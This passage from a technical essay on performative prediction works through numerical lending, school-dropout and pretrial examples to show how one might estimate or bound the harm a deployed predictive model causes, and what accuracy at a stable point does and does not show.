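| Moderate to high, students within 0.02 | 3,461 | 2.4 points higher | −2.5 to 7.3 |

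An increase of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But every interval in the table includes zero, and the estimate halves when the window is twice as wide. A 75% interval for the main estimate, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero, though this is only weak evidence of a benefit. The estimates for girls, non-White students and students from poorer families were all smaller than the main one, and none was statistically significant.

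The design passed its checks. Scores didn't cluster on either side of the cut-offs, and students just above and just below had similar attendance and backgrounds. But the sample was too small, because fewer than 1% of the 215,000 students were close enough to the lower cut-off to be included. If the true effect were 4.8 points, the researchers would have needed about twice as many students for it to reach two standard errors.

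Even a precise estimate would have measured only the effect of receiving one label rather than another, so it could not have shown how students would have fared without the system. And if a counsellor with fixed hours gave time to high-risk students by taking it from moderate-risk ones, that transfer would have appeared in the jump as a gain.

The researchers also tried a simpler model that used only the characteristics of schools and districts. Among the 11% of students it rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of those rated most at risk by a model that also used individual features. Since few students in either group were almost certain to graduate, the researchers argue that help that raised a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would add about as many graduates in either group. The individual scores brought little or no extra benefit over the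 simpler model.

### Successive versions of a model

The lender's archive contains variation of a different kind, because it has used more than one model. With θ = 0 it forecast 50% for the risky group and 70% defaulted. With θ = 0.2 it forecast 70% and 74% defaulted. If nothing else changed between the two rounds, the whole rise came from the forecasts, and

ε = (0.74 − 0.70)/0.20 = 0.2.

The lender can recover the missing baseline by subtracting the model's effect from the observed default rate. At the stable point, its forecast is 25 points above the no-model forecast. Each of those points raises the default rate by 0.2 points, so the model adds five points.

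Now suppose that a slight recession raises μ from 0.20 to 0.22 between the rounds. The default rate rises by 0.06, and the same calculation gives 0.06/0.20 = 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. If the lender then reached its new stable point of 0.275, it would estimate the harm as 8.25 points when the true figure was 5.5. If a recovery lowered μ by the same amount instead, the calculation would give 0.1.

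The error in the estimate is the drift divided by the change in the forecast, so it grows as retraining settles and the forecast changes less. The table shows the error that a drift of two points between rounds causes for each pair of successive models.

| Models compared | Change in forecast | Change in defaults caused by the model | Estimate of ε without drift | Estimate if defaults drift up 2 points | Estimate if defaults drift down 2 points |
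|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.20 | 20 points | 4 points | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.20 and 0.24 | 4 points | 0.8 points | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.24 and 0.248 | 0.8 points | 0.16 points | 0.2 | 2.7 | −2.3 |

Estimates that differ widely from one pair to the next are a sign of drift. Comparing the two groups of applicants can also help. If a recession adds two points to everybody's default rate, the first pair of models gives an estimate of 0.3 for the risky group but 0.1 for the safe group, whose forecasts went down. The average, 0.2, is correct. But if the recession widens the gap between the groups, as a rise in μ does, both groups give the same wrong estimate, 0.3.

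The lender can avoid the problem by running the old and new versions side by side for a while and assigning applicants to them at random. Drift then affects both versions equally.

The Wisconsin researchers also tried to use yearly retraining as a source of variation. They trained one model to predict graduation from students' features and another that also received the department's score and label. If the warnings changed outcomes and similar students had received different scores in different years, the extra inputs should have improved the predictions. On students held out of training, both models had a squared error of 0.052, and their AUCs were 0.862 and 0.863. The warnings may have had no effect, or the yearly models may have been too alike for the test to work, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

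Statisticians have recently begun to compute confidence intervals for the results of repeated retraining. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) derives the large-sample distribution of the retrained models. It also adapts prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of observed outcomes with a model's predictions for many other cases. This method could suit a lender that has to wait years to see who defaults.

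A retrained model can miss the stable point because its sample is finite or because retraining hasn't finished. A later paper with the same main title, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), builds confidence regions that account for unfinished retraining. Its tests used synthetic data, partly simulated education data, and a system that routes queries among language models.

In the lending example, the last step after two refits was 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.24. If each step is at most a fraction q of the one before, the remaining distance is at most 0.04 × q/(1 − q). This limit is 0.01 if q is 0.2 and 0.04 if q is 0.5, so the lender needs an upper bound on the strength of the feedback to calculate the interval. Even a perfect interval around the stable point wouldn't measure harm, because different values of ε can lead to the same stable point.

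### Decisions and measurement errors

Predictions often affect people only through a decision, such as whether to offer a place on a course. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that randomness in the decision can identify this effect, even if the score behind it is deterministic. A lottery for scarce places works as well as a randomised prediction. If the lender gave the no-model interest rate to a tenth of risky applicants by lottery, it would see 70% of the winners default, compared with 75% of the others.

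Most variation in decisions, however, comes from human judgement. Suppose that loan officers waive the higher rate for a fifth of risky applicants, choosing those who impress them in interview. These applicants pay the no-model rate, and 62% of them default. The others pay the higher rate and 77% of them default, but 72% would have defaulted at the no-model rate. The lender would compare 77% with 62% and attribute 15 points of harm to the model instead of five. It couldn't detect the mistake from its records if they left out the officers' impressions. The evaluator can ask officers how they decide and check whether the applicants they favoured already had better histories.

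Errors in the features are another source of usable variation. A student's test score depends partly on luck on the day, so a model that uses the scores can make different predictions for two students of equal ability. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite work showing that an evaluator can use this variation if the structure of the errors is known. The evaluator could estimate the size of the errors from students who sat the test twice.

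Chance variation in a prediction is usable only if it affects the outcome solely through the prediction. If a scholarship depends on the same test score the model uses, the scholarship's effect gets mixed up with the model's. In lending, mistakes in credit files may be more common among people who move house often, who may also be more likely to default. One check is whether the supposedly random mistakes are associated with events before the prediction, which the prediction can't have caused.

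### A model more complex than the relationship it predicts

With stronger assumptions, a single deterministic model can be enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which the deployed model is quadratic and the true relationship is linear. Suppose that the outcome y depends on one feature x and the prediction ŷ:

y = 0.4x + 0.2ŷ,

and that the deployed model is ŷ = 0.5x + 0.3x². Substituting the model into the outcome gives

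y = 0.5x + 0.06x².

This is the curve in the records. The analyst doesn't know the coefficients but assumes that y = ax + bŷ, which means

y = (a + 0.5b)x + 0.3bx².

Matching the x² terms gives 0.3b = 0.06, so b = 0.2. Matching the x terms gives a + 0.5b = 0.5, so a = 0.4. The x² term in the records can come only from the prediction, because the analyst has assumed that the feature's own effect is linear. If the deployed model were ŷ = 0.5x, there would be no x² term, and the analyst would have one equation for two unknowns.

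Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for effects that are linear in the prediction and add to the effect of the features. It requires that the deployed model not be a constant multiple of any function the analyst allows for the features' effect. They call such a model overparameterised and expect the condition to hold often because modern models are so complex.

The analyst can't use the records to test whether the assumption is true. If predictions had no effect and the outcome were 0.5x + 0.06x², the records would be identical, and the analyst would still report an effect of 0.2.

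Retraining also removes the variation. In the example, a refit to the recorded curve gives ŷ = 0.5x + 0.06x². Deploying that model produces outcomes of 0.5x + 0.012x², and each further refit shrinks the x² term by another four fifths. The stable model is ŷ = 0.5x, under which the two effects can't be separated. The same happens under squared loss if the refitted model is flexible enough to match the average outcome exactly. If that average is g(x) + αf(x), the stable model is f(x) = g(x)/(1 − α), a constant multiple of the features' own effect. Variation from random noise and cut-offs remains as long as the organisation keeps using them.

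### Tests on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions in the same census experiment, which combined simulated outcomes with the real features of 195,665 people in California. A model fitted to the real incomes made the predictions during training, and a second model, fitted to randomly shuffled incomes, made very different predictions for the test. The researchers compared the test errors of models that took the recorded prediction as an input with those of models that didn't.

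In the previous section's failure case, the first model was linear and deterministic, and including its prediction doubled the error due to the switch when α was 0.5. The researchers then separately tried adding random noise to the first model's predictions, giving it quadratic terms, and rounding its predictions to four values. With each change, the model that used the prediction did as well as one trained directly on data from the second model. Without the prediction, the error still grew with α.

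Further tests varied the strength of each condition. With plenty of data, even a little noise was enough. When the features' effect and the analyst's model were both neural networks with three hidden units, including the prediction began to help once the deployed network had more than three hidden units. With only 5,000 records, the error and its variability grew with the distance between the old and new predictions. The researchers therefore recommend small updates to a model over large ones.

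Further experiments fit a simple linear model to nonlinear outcomes, using the income data and two other datasets, one of them on credit. Including the prediction as an input usually still helped. When predictions had almost no effect on outcomes, including them did slightly worse than leaving them out, because the misspecified model attributed some of the features' influence to the predictions.

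Because the researchers generated the outcomes, they knew that the effects were additive. The experiment shows that ordinary supervised learning can recover a prediction's effect when the conditions hold, but not how often real systems meet them. In Wisconsin, the same method found no effect.

### Repeated interactions with the same people

Digital platforms deal with the same users again and again, which opens another route. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, treat the platform as a controller that keeps adjusting to its users. Let x_t be what a user watches in week t and u_t what the platform recommends. Their model is

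x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t,
u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}).

What a user watches each week depends on the previous week's viewing and recommendations and on a random shock ξ_t, such as a news event. The new recommendations depend on current viewing and the previous recommendations, with no added randomness. The aim is to find g, the effect of recommendations on viewing.

The evaluator needs users who watched the same things in one week but got different recommendations. Their recommendations can differ only if they also differed the week before. A shock to viewing in that earlier week creates the difference, because the platform responds to it. But the shock also affects viewing the following week, so a second shock is needed then to make some of these users' viewing match again. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive weeks identify the effect if the shocks can push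 viewing to any level and the platform responds sufficiently to changes in viewing. With fewer than two shocks, the effect may not be identifiable.

If all the relationships are linear, one shock is enough for an evaluator who observes more of each user's history. For this case, Cheng and colleagues first estimate how viewing predicts the next recommendations and the next viewing, then measure how the unexplained parts of the recommendations and of later viewing are related. Either result could give an outside investigator a lower bound on a platform's performative power without an experiment.

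The method assumes that only the recent past matters. A lender that reset each borrower's interest rate every year, using the latest payments and the previous rate, might fit the model. But if a borrower's unrecorded wealth affected payments year after year, the shocks would no longer be independent and the estimate could be wrong.

An evaluator can test the assumption by adjusting for more of each person's history and seeing whether the estimate changes, but long histories rarely repeat. In the paper's first version, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) estimated how price affects demand for avocados in the United States, using sales data from 2015 to 2018. Adjusting for one or three past periods gave nearly the same estimate. With five periods, 4.6% of the data had a history that never occurred with a high price, and with nine, 25.9% did, so the estimate was undefined.

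Software that automatically fills in missing comparisons can hide how many are missing. In Cheng and colleagues' simulation of a recommender system, one user gave higher ratings to topics the system had recently recommended. Adjusting for one past step, they estimated the user's average rating after a recommendation of one topic as 4.74, close to the true 4.76. When they adjusted for more steps and used the overall average rating wherever a comparison was missing, the estimate fell, then rose again as they added data. Reports from such software should therefore include the share of missing comparisons.

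### What to log

All these methods depend on records that many organisations don't keep. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that standard datasets for machine learning research rarely include the predictions people received. An organisation that wants to be able to measure its model's effect later should log the following from the first day:

- **Predictions.** Keep the exact score each person received, before rounding and at the time it was issued, together with the features the model used. Rerunning the model later on corrected features may give a different score.
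- **Versions.** Record which model produced each score. If the organisation used noise or random assignment, it should also record each person's chance of getting each prediction.
- **Thresholds.** Keep every cut-off and margin of error, including later changes. Without the 0.785 threshold and the margins around the scores, nobody could have carried out the Wisconsin comparison.
- **Dates.** Record when each model went into use and when each prediction, decision and outcome occurred. The lender can't calculate 0.04/0.20 unless it knows which default rate belongs to which forecast.

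A record of what people did with each prediction is just as useful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin ran its system until 2023 without systematically collecting data on the help schools gave in response to the scores. Evaluators could therefore estimate the effect of a label but not of any tutoring or counselling that followed it. Software changes had also left them without log-in data from before 2018, so they couldn't tell which districts had looked at the scores in the system's first years.

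## Bounding the harm when no comparison survives

Suppose an evaluator takes over the lender's stable model and finds no such log. The model has always given the same forecast to everyone with the same record, nobody kept the earlier versions, and the records from before the launch come from a different economy. The evaluator can't estimate the harm from these data but can calculate a range of possible values, which narrows with each added assumption.

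### The range with no assumptions

With the model in use, 75% of the risky group default. Nobody knows what the rate would be without the model, but it must be between 0% and 100%, so the model could have raised the rate by as much as 75 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 25.

The economist Charles Manski derived ranges of this kind in 1990. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains, he split the average outcome under each policy into observed and unobserved parts and set the unobserved part first to 0 and then to 1. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies the same idea to a system that matches reviewers with papers. The researchers replaced each missing rating with the lowest score on the questionnaire and then with the highest.

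For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide. This holds even if loan officers used their own judgement to exempt half the applicants from the model, because half of the outcomes under each policy would still be missing. The range always includes zero, as *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) points out, so it can't show whether the model helps or harms. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case ranges on missing survey data in the 1950s and abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

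These bounds are more useful when the bad outcome is rare. If only 2% of a group default under the model, the model can't have caused more than two defaults per hundred people, whatever else is unknown.

### Capping the sensitivity

The evaluator can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strongly the model can affect default. Suppose the chance of default moves by at most 0.3 per unit of θ. The stable model is 0.25 away from θ = 0, so it can have moved the risky group's rate by at most 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. The no-model rate then lies between 67.5% and 82.5%. This range is 15 points wide instead of 100, and it contains the true rate of 70%. But the model might still have raised or lowered default by up to 7.5 points, because a cap on the size of an effect always allows an effect of zero and so leaves its sign open.

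| Cap per unit of θ | Possible no-model default rate | Possible effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% to 77.5% | 2.5 points lower to 2.5 higher |
| 0.2 | 70% to 80% | 5 points lower to 5 higher |
| 0.3 | 67.5% to 82.5% | 7.5 points lower to 7.5 higher |
| 1 | 50% to 100% | 25 points lower to 25 higher |
| 3 or more | 0% to 100% | 25 points lower to 75 higher |

A cap of 0.1 is wrong in this example, and it would lead the evaluator to report that the harm is at most 2.5 points when it is really five. The lender's records wouldn't reveal the mistake. With 1,000 risky applicants, sampling error adds about two points to each end of the range. More records would reduce that error but not the uncertainty about ε. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves more generally that if a learner knows the parameters of the distribution map only to within certain intervals,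 some error remains in proportion to the width of those intervals, however much pre-deployment data it has.

Reporting results for several caps is therefore better than defending one. The evaluator can also work backwards from a decision. If a regulator would act on a harm of four points, the relevant cap is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, and the parties can debate whether interest rates could affect default that strongly.

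The cap has to apply to the group in question, because a cap that is tight for the whole population can be very loose for a minority. Perdomo and colleagues define sensitivity for the whole data distribution. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) does too, using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose that a cap of 0.3 in total variation applies to all applicants, that a fifth of them are risky, and that 15% of all applicants are now both risky and default. Without the model, that 15% could have been anywhere from 7.5% to the full 20%, so the risky group's default rate could have been anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

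### Assumptions that settle the sign

One way to settle the sign of the effect is to assume that a higher interest rate never helps anybody repay. The model then can't have lowered default in the risky group, and the range under the 0.3 cap shrinks to between zero and 7.5 points of harm. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response. It is plausible for interest rates alone but less so if the lender also gives high-risk borrowers advice or more time to pay.

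The outcomes of applicants who happened to receive the no-model forecast can help narrow the bounds. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that people with similar features would have similar average outcomes under the same treatment. They use the outcomes of people who received a treatment to bound what the outcomes would have been for people who could not have received it. In tests on two partly simulated datasets, their bounds were narrower than bounds based only on the outcome's lowest and highest possible values.

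Suppose the lender also has applicants with a middling record, X = 0. Every model of the form 1/2 + θX gives them a forecast of 50%, and half of them default. If the evaluator can argue that, at the same interest rate, the risky group's default rate would be at most 22 points higher than the middling group's, then at most 72% of the risky group would default without the model, and the harm is at least three points. If the limit were 25 points or more, the sign of the model's effect would be unknown again. The limit has to come from knowledge about borrowers that isn't in the lender's records, and Khan and colleagues say the same about the choice of features and the measure of similarity.

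### Bounds for a model that nobody has tried

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses a sensitivity cap to bound the performative risk of an untried model. The authors wanted to help a firm find a model with low performative risk without deploying too many bad ones.

Let θ be the deployed model and θ′ the untried one. The firm can already calculate Risk(θ′, D(θ)), the new model's loss on current data. What it can't observe is how the data would change. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between data points, and the data move by at most ε per unit of change in the model, then the change in the data can alter the loss by at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖. Therefore

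Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − Lε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + Lε‖θ − θ′‖.

These are performative confidence bounds. If the firm has deployed several models, each one gives a range for the untried model's risk, and the risk must lie within all of these ranges.

A lender at the stable point is considering the performative optimum, 0.333, which has a loss of 0.1944 on current data. With L = 1 and a cap of 0.3, the bounds on its risk after deployment are 0.169 and 0.219. The true value, 0.1833, lies between them, but so does the present model's risk of 0.1875, so the lender can't tell whether the change would be an improvement.

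The same formula can bound harm if the loss is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, averaged over the risky group. Every model then has a loss of 0.75 on current data, and the bounds for θ′ = 0 are 0.75 ± 0.075, the capped range from before. The formula also shows that the lender can safely raise θ to about 0.41 if a regulator won't tolerate a default rate above 80% in the risky group. The bounds widen with distance from the current model, so they are more useful for approving small updates than for comparing the current model with a distant baseline.

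They assume that the loss doesn't jump as the data change and that a given model always produces the same data. The firm also has to supply L and ε. It can work out L from the loss function, but ε describes how people respond. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* that ε is hard to measure in advance because it depends on the whole distribution map. Their search method doesn't need ε, but it learns by deploying one model after another, so it doesn't give a range for the no-model rate to an evaluator who can't deploy anything.

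### Acting on a range that includes zero

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, faced this problem with a risk score that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, used in deciding whether to release people before trial. The score adds up points for factors such as age, pending charges and past convictions, and flags anyone with at least four points as being at elevated risk of a new violent offence. The same factors always produce the same flag. The researchers had 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomized whether judges saw the scores, but it did not vary the scores themselves.

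Researchers studying a pretrial risk score calculated the range of results each alternative scoring rule might produce, then chose the rule whose worst case compared best with the existing one. The method safely flagged fewer people when they gave little weight to a new violent offence, but kept the existing rule when they gave it a lot. It also kept the existing bail recommendations, because the data were too noisy to support a change.

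This protects people from a badly chosen replacement, but it favors whatever is already in use. A lender that followed it would keep a harmful model in place because nobody could prove that removing it was safe. An evaluator can apply the same method with using no model as the fallback, and the lender would then have to show that the model's worst case was acceptable. When the range includes zero, the choice of fallback may decide whether the lender keeps the model.

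### Small changes and staged withdrawal

If the evaluator can persuade the lender to change the model, the change will produce new evidence. The table shows what happens as the lender reduces θ in stages, assuming borrowers respond at once, nothing else changes, and the cap of 0.3 holds.

| Model in use | Default rate observed | Possible no-model rate | Possible effect of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
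| 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% to 82.5% | 7.5 points lower to 7.5 higher |
| 0.20 | 74% | 68% to 80% | 5 points lower to 7 higher |
| 0.10 | 72% | 69% to 75% | none to 6 points higher |
| 0.05 | 71% | 69.5% to 72.5% | 2.5 to 5.5 points higher |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 5 points higher |

A small change risks little harm to borrowers but is not very informative. Lowering θ from 0.25 to 0.20 leaves the sign of the effect unknown unless the evaluator also assumes that the effect is linear all the way to θ = 0. The one-point drop is also hard to detect. The evaluator needs about 15,000 risky applicants under each model before the difference is twice its standard error, compared with about 640 under each policy for the five-point drop from full withdrawal.

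Withdrawing the model harms the people it helps. In the safe group, the default rate would rise from 25% to 30%. Hospital patients might lose warnings that were saving lives. A lender can limit the harm by withdrawing the model from a few randomly chosen branches at a time and using the other branches to account for changes in the economy.

Lags make both approaches understate the effect, as in the example from Brown and colleagues in which only a fixed share of the population responds to the current model each round. If that share is a fifth, default in the risky group falls from 75% to 74% in the first round after full withdrawal and to 73.2% in the second. The second drop is 0.8 times the first, and if later drops keep shrinking by that ratio, the total will be 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. Two rounds are therefore enough in principle to estimate the total effect, but a small change in the economy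 would distort the estimate.

Waiting doesn't help if the model has done lasting damage, and people may have lost the ability to manage without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on this kind of skill loss as scarce.

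If the drop in doctors' unaided detection rate is real, withdrawing the AI to measure its benefit would overstate that benefit. Suppose doctors with AI found growths in 30% of patients. Comparing that with their current unaided rate of 22.4% would give a benefit of 7.6 percentage points, although the AI had added only 1.6 points to their earlier rate of 28.4%.

Starting with newcomers reduces this problem. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's feed algorithm had a clear effect only on users who hadn't been using it. A lender could likewise withhold the model from some first-time borrowers, who carry no debts from its earlier loans. First-time borrowers may default at a different rate from established ones, so the lender should compare those without the model to other first-time borrowers who still get the model's rates.

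### Places that never adopted the model

A lender that never used the model can serve as a comparison without any change to anyone's loan. Because it has no lingering effects from past use of the model, the comparison also includes lasting damage that withdrawing the model would not reveal.

Lenders differ, so comparing them gives only a range for the harm. Suppose that 71% of risky applicants default at a bank without the model, and the evaluator judges that this rate would differ by at most three points between the two banks if both treated applicants alike. The first lender's rate without the model would then be between 68% and 74%, so its model has raised default by one to seven points. Every value in that range is an increase, but only because of the three-point limit. An evaluator would normally check such a limit by comparing the two banks' records from before the launch, but here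 those records are missing or unusable.

The model may also have affected the second bank, which did not adopt it. If risky borrowers who were offered high rates went there instead, its default rate may have risen, which would hide some of the harm. The second bank's loan officers have their own policy, so the comparison is with that policy, not with a flat forecast of 50% for everybody.

Comparing against non-adopters is the sensible first step because it puts no borrower at risk. If several non-adopters with different kinds of customers all have default rates below 75% among risky applicants, the case for a staged withdrawal is much stronger. If their rates fall on both sides of 75%, the evaluator has learned little about the sign of the effect, and the smallest experiment that could determine it is a withdrawal limited to first-time borrowers at a few branches.

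## What accuracy at a stable point shows

Comparisons with other banks and staged withdrawals take time to arrange, and meanwhile the lender can point to its record. It forecast that 75% of risky applicants would default, 75% did, and refitting the model to the latest data does not change it. The evaluator has to decide how much this shows about the forecasts before asking what it shows about the borrowers.

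Accuracy at a stable point shows that no rival model fits the present data better. In the lending example, a rival with parameter θ has a loss of 0.1875 + (θ − 0.25)² on the current data, which is higher than the deployed model's loss of 0.1875.

That conclusion depends on which alternative models the evaluator tries. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the lender's software can only give everyone the same forecast. A forecast of 50% would be stable, because it is the best single forecast when half of all applicants default. But 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default, so the forecast would be 20 points off for every applicant. An evaluator should therefore fit a more flexible model than the lender's before accepting that the forecasts are as good as the data allow.

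The test compares all models on data that the deployed model produced, no matter how many rivals the evaluator includes. If the lender switched to a rival, the data would change and the rival's loss would be 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². The model with θ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on current data but would have a loss of 0.20 if deployed. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), a paper on prediction in evolving networks, calls optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement" because it concerns the data that would have resulted from some other model.

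### How far away the best model can be

Under some conditions, the best model can't be far from the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues proved this for a loss that is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data. If the distribution map has sensitivity ε, every stable point and every performative optimum satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, let d be the distance between θ_S and θ_O. On the data from the stable point, θ_S has the lowest loss, and strong convexity means the loss of θ_O is higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying θ_O would move the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. The optimum can't have a higher performative risk than the stable point, so this reduction must be at least as large as the extra loss. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

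For the lender, L is 1 when θ is between 0 and 0.5, and γ is 2, so the optimum lies within 0.2 of the stable point. The actual distance is 0.083, and moving to the optimum would lower the loss by only about 2%, from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The stable model is therefore close to the best the lender could have, judged on accuracy alone.

Perdomo and colleagues also use the distance to derive a limit on the difference in loss, 2Lε(L_θ + Lε)/γ, where L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit of θ. For the lender, L_θ is 2 and the limit is 0.44. Forecasting 50% for everybody gives a loss of only 0.25, so the limit, though correct, is too loose to exclude anything.

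In a simulation built on a public credit dataset, applicants could adjust two features to improve their scores. Retraining ended close to the optimum when applicants responded weakly, but when they responded strongly, the model oscillated and never settled.

The larger obstacle is that the bound depends on ε, which an evaluator can't determine from a stable model's records. For each of the four earlier worlds that give the lender identical records, the table adds the best model with θ between 0 and 0.5. The bound depends on the size of ε but not its sign.

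| μ | ε | Stable model's loss | Best model | Best model's loss | Bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.2 | 0.1875 | 0.214 | 0.1857 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.1875 | 0.333 | 0.1833 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.1000 | 0.6 |

The stable model is the best available in the first world. In the last, another model would cut the loss by almost half, and the bound is no help because no permitted model is more than 0.25 away from the stable one. The lender's accuracy is the same in all four worlds, so the accuracy figures can't rule out the last one. An evaluator who can defend a cap on ε, perhaps from evidence about how interest rates affect repayment, can rule it out.

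### When retraining finds the worst model

Miller and colleagues show how bad a stable point can be. With a single parameter, their example works as follows. The model is a number θ between −10 and 10, and deploying it produces a single outcome, z = εθ. The loss is

−βθz + γθ²/2.

With γ = β = 1, the loss equals half the squared forecast error, (θ − z)²/2, minus z²/2. For any given data, it therefore ranks models as squared error would. The −z²/2 term also lowers the loss as the outcome moves away from zero in either direction. A trading firm might have a loss like this if its forecasts moved prices and it profited from large swings.

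The z²/2 term doesn't affect refitting, because z is fixed once the data are collected. If a model φ is in use, the outcome is εφ, so the best fit is θ = εφ. With ε = 0.75, each refit shrinks the model by a quarter, and a model θ has a loss of −0.25θ² on the outcome it produces.

| Refits so far | Model θ | Outcome z | Loss of the deployed model | Lowest possible loss on that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
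| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | −25 | −28.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.63 | −14.1 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5.63 | 4.22 | −7.9 | −8.9 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 3.16 | −4.4 | −5.0 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each refit, the firm can expect the new model to lower its loss. At the first, it expects a fall from −25 to −28.1, but deploying the model moves the outcome towards zero and the loss rises to −14.1. With repeated refitting, the forecast and the outcome both approach 0, where there is no forecast error. The loss there is also 0, which is higher than that of any other available model. The best models, 10 and −10, have a loss of −25. If θ could range from −100 to 100, the best loss would be −2,500, so there is no limit to how far a stable point can fall short of the best model.

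The same thing happens for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, here between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, zero is both the stable point and the best model. Above 1, retraining pushes θ away from zero to the edge of the range, where the best models are. So in this example, the firm can meet the standard condition for convergence, ε < γ/β, and still converge to its worst option.

The distance bound still holds, but it excludes no models. The largest possible θ is 10, so L is 10β and the optimum must lie within 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15 of the stable point, but every model is already within 10 of zero. Miller and colleagues show that this happens in their example whenever ε exceeds γ/(2β).

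Passing that threshold makes a bad outcome possible but not certain. The lender's threshold is also 0.5, and the last world in the earlier table exceeds it. The stable model's loss there is 0.1875, between the best available, 0.10, and the worst, 0.25. Miller and colleagues also identify problems in which performative risk stays convex, with no misleading local minima, however strong the model's influence. One example is an election forecast that is scored by squared error and shifts the final margin by discouraging turnout. In such cases, an organisation can find the optimum by making small changes and keeping those that lower its loss in use, but it must deploy each change to measure that loss.

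The loss in Miller and colleagues' example rewards something besides accuracy, and a defender of stability could fairly object to that. If forecast error were all that mattered, zero would be the best model there. A similar example uses ordinary squared error, so the objection does not apply to it.

### Forecasts that pass the tests and explain nothing

Perdomo considers a standard way of checking forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome y. The evaluator chooses a weight c(x, p) that can depend on a person's features x and the forecast p, multiplies each forecast's error, y − p, by the weight, and averages the results. The forecasts pass if the average is close to zero. Giving everybody a weight of 1 tests whether the forecasts are right on average. The evaluator can also check only the high forecasts by giving all others a weight of 0. Forecasts that pass a collection of such tests are called multicalibrated.

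Forecasts that pass the right tests are also stable. Let h be a rival model, evaluated on the data that the current forecasts produce. Expanding the square gives

E(y − h)² − E(y − p)² = E(p − h)² + 2E[(y − p)(p − h)].

If the current forecasts pass the tests with weights p and h, the last term is zero, and the rival's loss is higher by E(p − h)², which can't be negative. Perdomo proves a version that allows for small errors in the tests. A lender that reports good calibration may therefore be offering much the same evidence as one that reports stability.

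His example has no features, so everyone gets a forecast from the same source. If the forecast p is at most 0.5, the outcome happens with probability p + 0.01, and if it is higher, with probability p − 0.01. No single forecast is exactly right, since the outcome always misses it by one point. Suppose instead that the forecaster chooses at random between 50% and a value slightly higher, 0.5 + α. The first forecast is one point too low and the second one point too high. For a weight c(p), the average weighted error is

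0.005 × [c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)].

If c is continuous, this shrinks to zero as α does. The forecaster can therefore pass any continuous test within any margin of error by choosing a small enough α. Only a test that treats two almost identical forecasts differently would reveal the error, and the discrepancy would be just one percentage point.

These forecasts are useless as predictions because they explain none of the variance in outcomes. They are always about 50%, the outcome happens about half the time, and the squared loss is about 0.25, the same as for guessing 50% on a coin toss. If the forecaster announced 0% instead, the outcome would happen 1% of the time and the loss would be 0.01. Announcing 100% would give the same loss, although the people concerned might care a great deal which one the forecaster chose. The calibrated forecasts have about 25 times the lowest achievable loss, and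 to three decimal places no single forecast has a higher loss.

An evaluator looking at the records would probably conclude that the outcome is unpredictable by nature, when the forecasts made it unpredictable. Perdomo points out that the construction can be repeated for every combination of features, so collecting more information about people wouldn't expose the problem.

The example depends on an outcome that follows the forecast almost point for point. The forecast has much less effect in the lending example. A risky applicant's chance of default stays between 60% and 80% whatever the lender forecasts, so no forecast could make the outcome nearly certain. Good calibration is therefore reassuring only when there is evidence, for example from an experiment, that the model has little effect on outcomes. Without that evidence, the evaluator can't tell whether the remaining error is unavoidable.

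### Why ordinary training leads to stability

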